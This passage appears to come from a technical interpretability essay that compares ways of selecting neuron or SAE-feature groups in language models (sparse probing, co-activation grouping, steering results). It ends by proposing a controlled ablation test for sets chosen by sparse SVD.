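Sparse probing, an approach from 2023, selects neurons that predict a label. A researcher marks which tokens or texts have some property, such as being in French, then trains a linear classifier that can use at most k neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did this for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models. They started with the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the property, then repeatedly trained a classifier and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights until k had fallen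 from 256 to 1.

How accuracy changes with k gives a rough idea of how many neurons carry the property. For two-word phrases such as "social security", the classifier's error fell as k grew and then levelled off, perhaps at the number of neurons that the model uses. Usually one to five neurons detected a phrase notably better than the others, but the rest of the best 50 also did well individually, so there was no clear cutoff for which neurons belonged to the set. Single neurons were better detectors than random combinations of neurons, which supports searching along the neuron axes.

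If three neurons detect a property well and one doesn't, the cause may be superposition, but the model may also be combining neurons that each have a clear meaning. To recognise living female soccer players, for example, it could combine a neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. Larger models represented programming languages and facts about people with fewer neurons, but the number for parts of speech hardly changed. A larger model can also split one property among several neurons, for instance by using different neurons for abbreviations in all capitals and words in all capitals that indicate shouting. A small set of neurons may therefore represent a signal in one model but not in a model of another size.

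Accuracy also depends on the negative examples. One neuron scored above 0.95 out of 1 at detecting titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings. Even an accurate detector can show such a gap. If a neuron fires on 98% of title tokens and 2% of others, 98% of its detections are correct in a test with equal numbers of each. In ordinary text where titles make up only 1% of tokens, 33% of its detections are correct.

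Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron can predict a label without affecting the output, so they also ablated some of the neurons their probes selected. Zeroing the French neurons described earlier worsened predictions on French text but barely affected predictions on other kinds of text.

### Groups of features that are active together

The closest existing test of a sparse-SVD approach is probably in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025). They grouped SAE features from different layers of Gemma 2 2B by their activity, without labels or gradients, and then intervened on the groups.

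1. Run a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three solved examples, and record the SAE features at every layer.
2. Keep each feature that is among the five most active in its layer at some token.
3. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
4. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, and treat each set of features that remain linked as a group.

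They then ablated each group and measured the change in next-token probabilities. Usually only two or three groups had a large effect. On the China prompt, ablating the group for China changed the top answer from "Beijing" (97% probability) to "Madrid" (39%). Ablating the group for capital cities made "the" the most likely next token (12%).

To steer the model, Deng and colleagues ablated a group that matched the question and amplified another. They counted the attempt as a success if the model answered the question implied by the amplified group, for example by naming Nigeria's capital when asked about China's. In the table, a "concept" is a country, word or verb, and a "relation" is what the question asks about it, such as its capital or its French translation. The figures are success rates in percent.

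| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96 | 93 | 90 |
| Translations of 11 words | 75 | 98 | 64 |
| Transformations of 8 verbs | 48 | 23 | 19 |

On the country task, using only the most influential feature for each concept and relation gave 83%, 83% and 75%, so using groups helped. The larger Gemma 2 9B reached 93%, 97% and 92% with groups. Results for verbs were much worse, and steering towards synonyms, antonyms or past tenses almost never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads handle such relations better than a group of features that promotes certain words.

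Side effects followed the same pattern. Before ablation, the model answered all the questions correctly. Ablating groups for country facts left its accuracy on other questions at 93% or higher. Ablating groups for verbs lowered it to between 63% and 73%, even on questions about countries and translations.

The high success rates call for some caution. The steering prompts were worded differently from those used to find the groups, which is a good check, but Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that worked best on the same steering tests. For country concepts, the success rate was 96% at a strength of 0.10 and only 54% at 0.20. They also chose or merged groups by hand, partly according to what ablation did to the output, so only the list of candidates was produced without supervision.

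The linking rule is also less strict than it appears. A prompt of this kind has only about 30 tokens, and two features that are both active only at the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever each represents. Features linked through a chain can also be weakly correlated with each other. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62. After four links it can be negative. The features in a group that spans many layers therefore need not share one token pattern, whereas those in a sparse SVD component would.

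Shafran and colleagues also tested groups of neurons selected without labels, using their SNMF patterns to steer the model. The patterns moved generated text towards the intended concept better than SAE features or directions computed from labelled examples did. This is encouraging for sparse factorisations of neurons, although the scores use the best of several steering strengths for each pattern.

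### What each selection rule can miss

| Selection by | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | Activation matrices with the same tokens or units | Small signals with a large effect |
| Co-activation of SAE features | Trained SAEs and a few prompts | Features that are active in many contexts |
| Labels | Examples with and without the property | Properties without labels; redundant neurons |
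| Effect on the output | A chosen output and the model's weights | Signals that affect other outputs; backup neurons |

Backup neurons are a problem for gradient methods as well as for ablation. If m = max(a₁, a₂), with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.9, the slope of m with respect to a₂ is zero, so a gradient method may ignore the second neuron. Sparse SVD may select both neurons if they vary together. It also doesn't require choosing a behaviour to study in advance, which is probably the best reason to use it even though it doesn't measure the neurons' effects.

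Paired inputs could narrow the gap between the rules. A researcher could subtract the activations for "The parent" from those for "The parents", do the same for many other pairs, and run a sparse SVD on the uncentred table of differences. The subtraction would remove most variation unrelated to grammatical number. The method still wouldn't use the later weights, but the data would contain fewer large, irrelevant patterns for it to pick up.

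### A fair test of a sparse-SVD set

The studies above don't test whether a set chosen by sparse SVD has more effect on the model's behavior than other sets of the same size. A proposed design for such a test follows.

1. Choose the neurons, their number and the amount of sparsity on one group of documents. Write down what signal the set seems to carry and which predictions it should affect.
2. Mean-ablate the set on held-out documents and measure the change in those predictions.
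3. Repeat this with many random sets that match the original in size, layer and activation magnitude.
4. Repeat it with a set of the same size that RelP or integrated gradients selects on the first group of documents.
5. Measure the effect of every set on unrelated text and tasks.

The random sets need careful matching, as the ablation of universal neurons showed. Matching neurons one by one isn't enough, because the neurons in a sparse-SVD set vary together. Suppose 20 neurons each have a variance of 1 and all write to the residual stream along the same direction. If they are uncorrelated, ablating them removes a variance of 20 along that direction. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance removed is 210. A larger disturbance will usually do more damage whatever the neurons represent, so ablating the random sets should also change the layer's output by about as much as ablating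 the selected set. Other sparse components from the same layer would be a useful extra control.

With 999 random sets, a sparse-SVD set with a larger effect than all of them would be significant at the 0.001 level. The set chosen by gradients indicates roughly how large an effect is achievable. If the loss on the relevant predictions rises by 0.05 for the average random set, 0.30 for the sparse-SVD set and 0.55 for the gradient set, sparse SVD has achieved half of the gradient set's improvement over chance. That would be a good result for a method that doesn't use the output.

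The effect should also be specific. If a set seems to signal that text is in French, ablating it should harm predictions on French text much more than on English text or code. Patching can test this more precisely by inserting the set's activations from an English sentence into the model's run on the matching French sentence. The predictions should then shift towards English, while the same patch with a random set should have little effect.

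If ablating the selected neurons has no effect, the model may have a backup. Ablating them together with all their near-duplicates would reveal some backups, though not those in other layers. Keeping the set and ablating the rest of the layer would show whether the set is enough by itself.

To test whether two models use a shared signal in the same way, a researcher can ablate each model's own set and record how much the loss rises at each token. If they do, the loss should rise at the same tokens in both models. Some tokens are easy to disrupt in any model, so the researcher should first subtract the average increase in loss from ablating the random sets. The models must split text into the same tokens, or the researcher needs a way to match their tokens, but no neuron in one model has to correspond to a neuron in the other.
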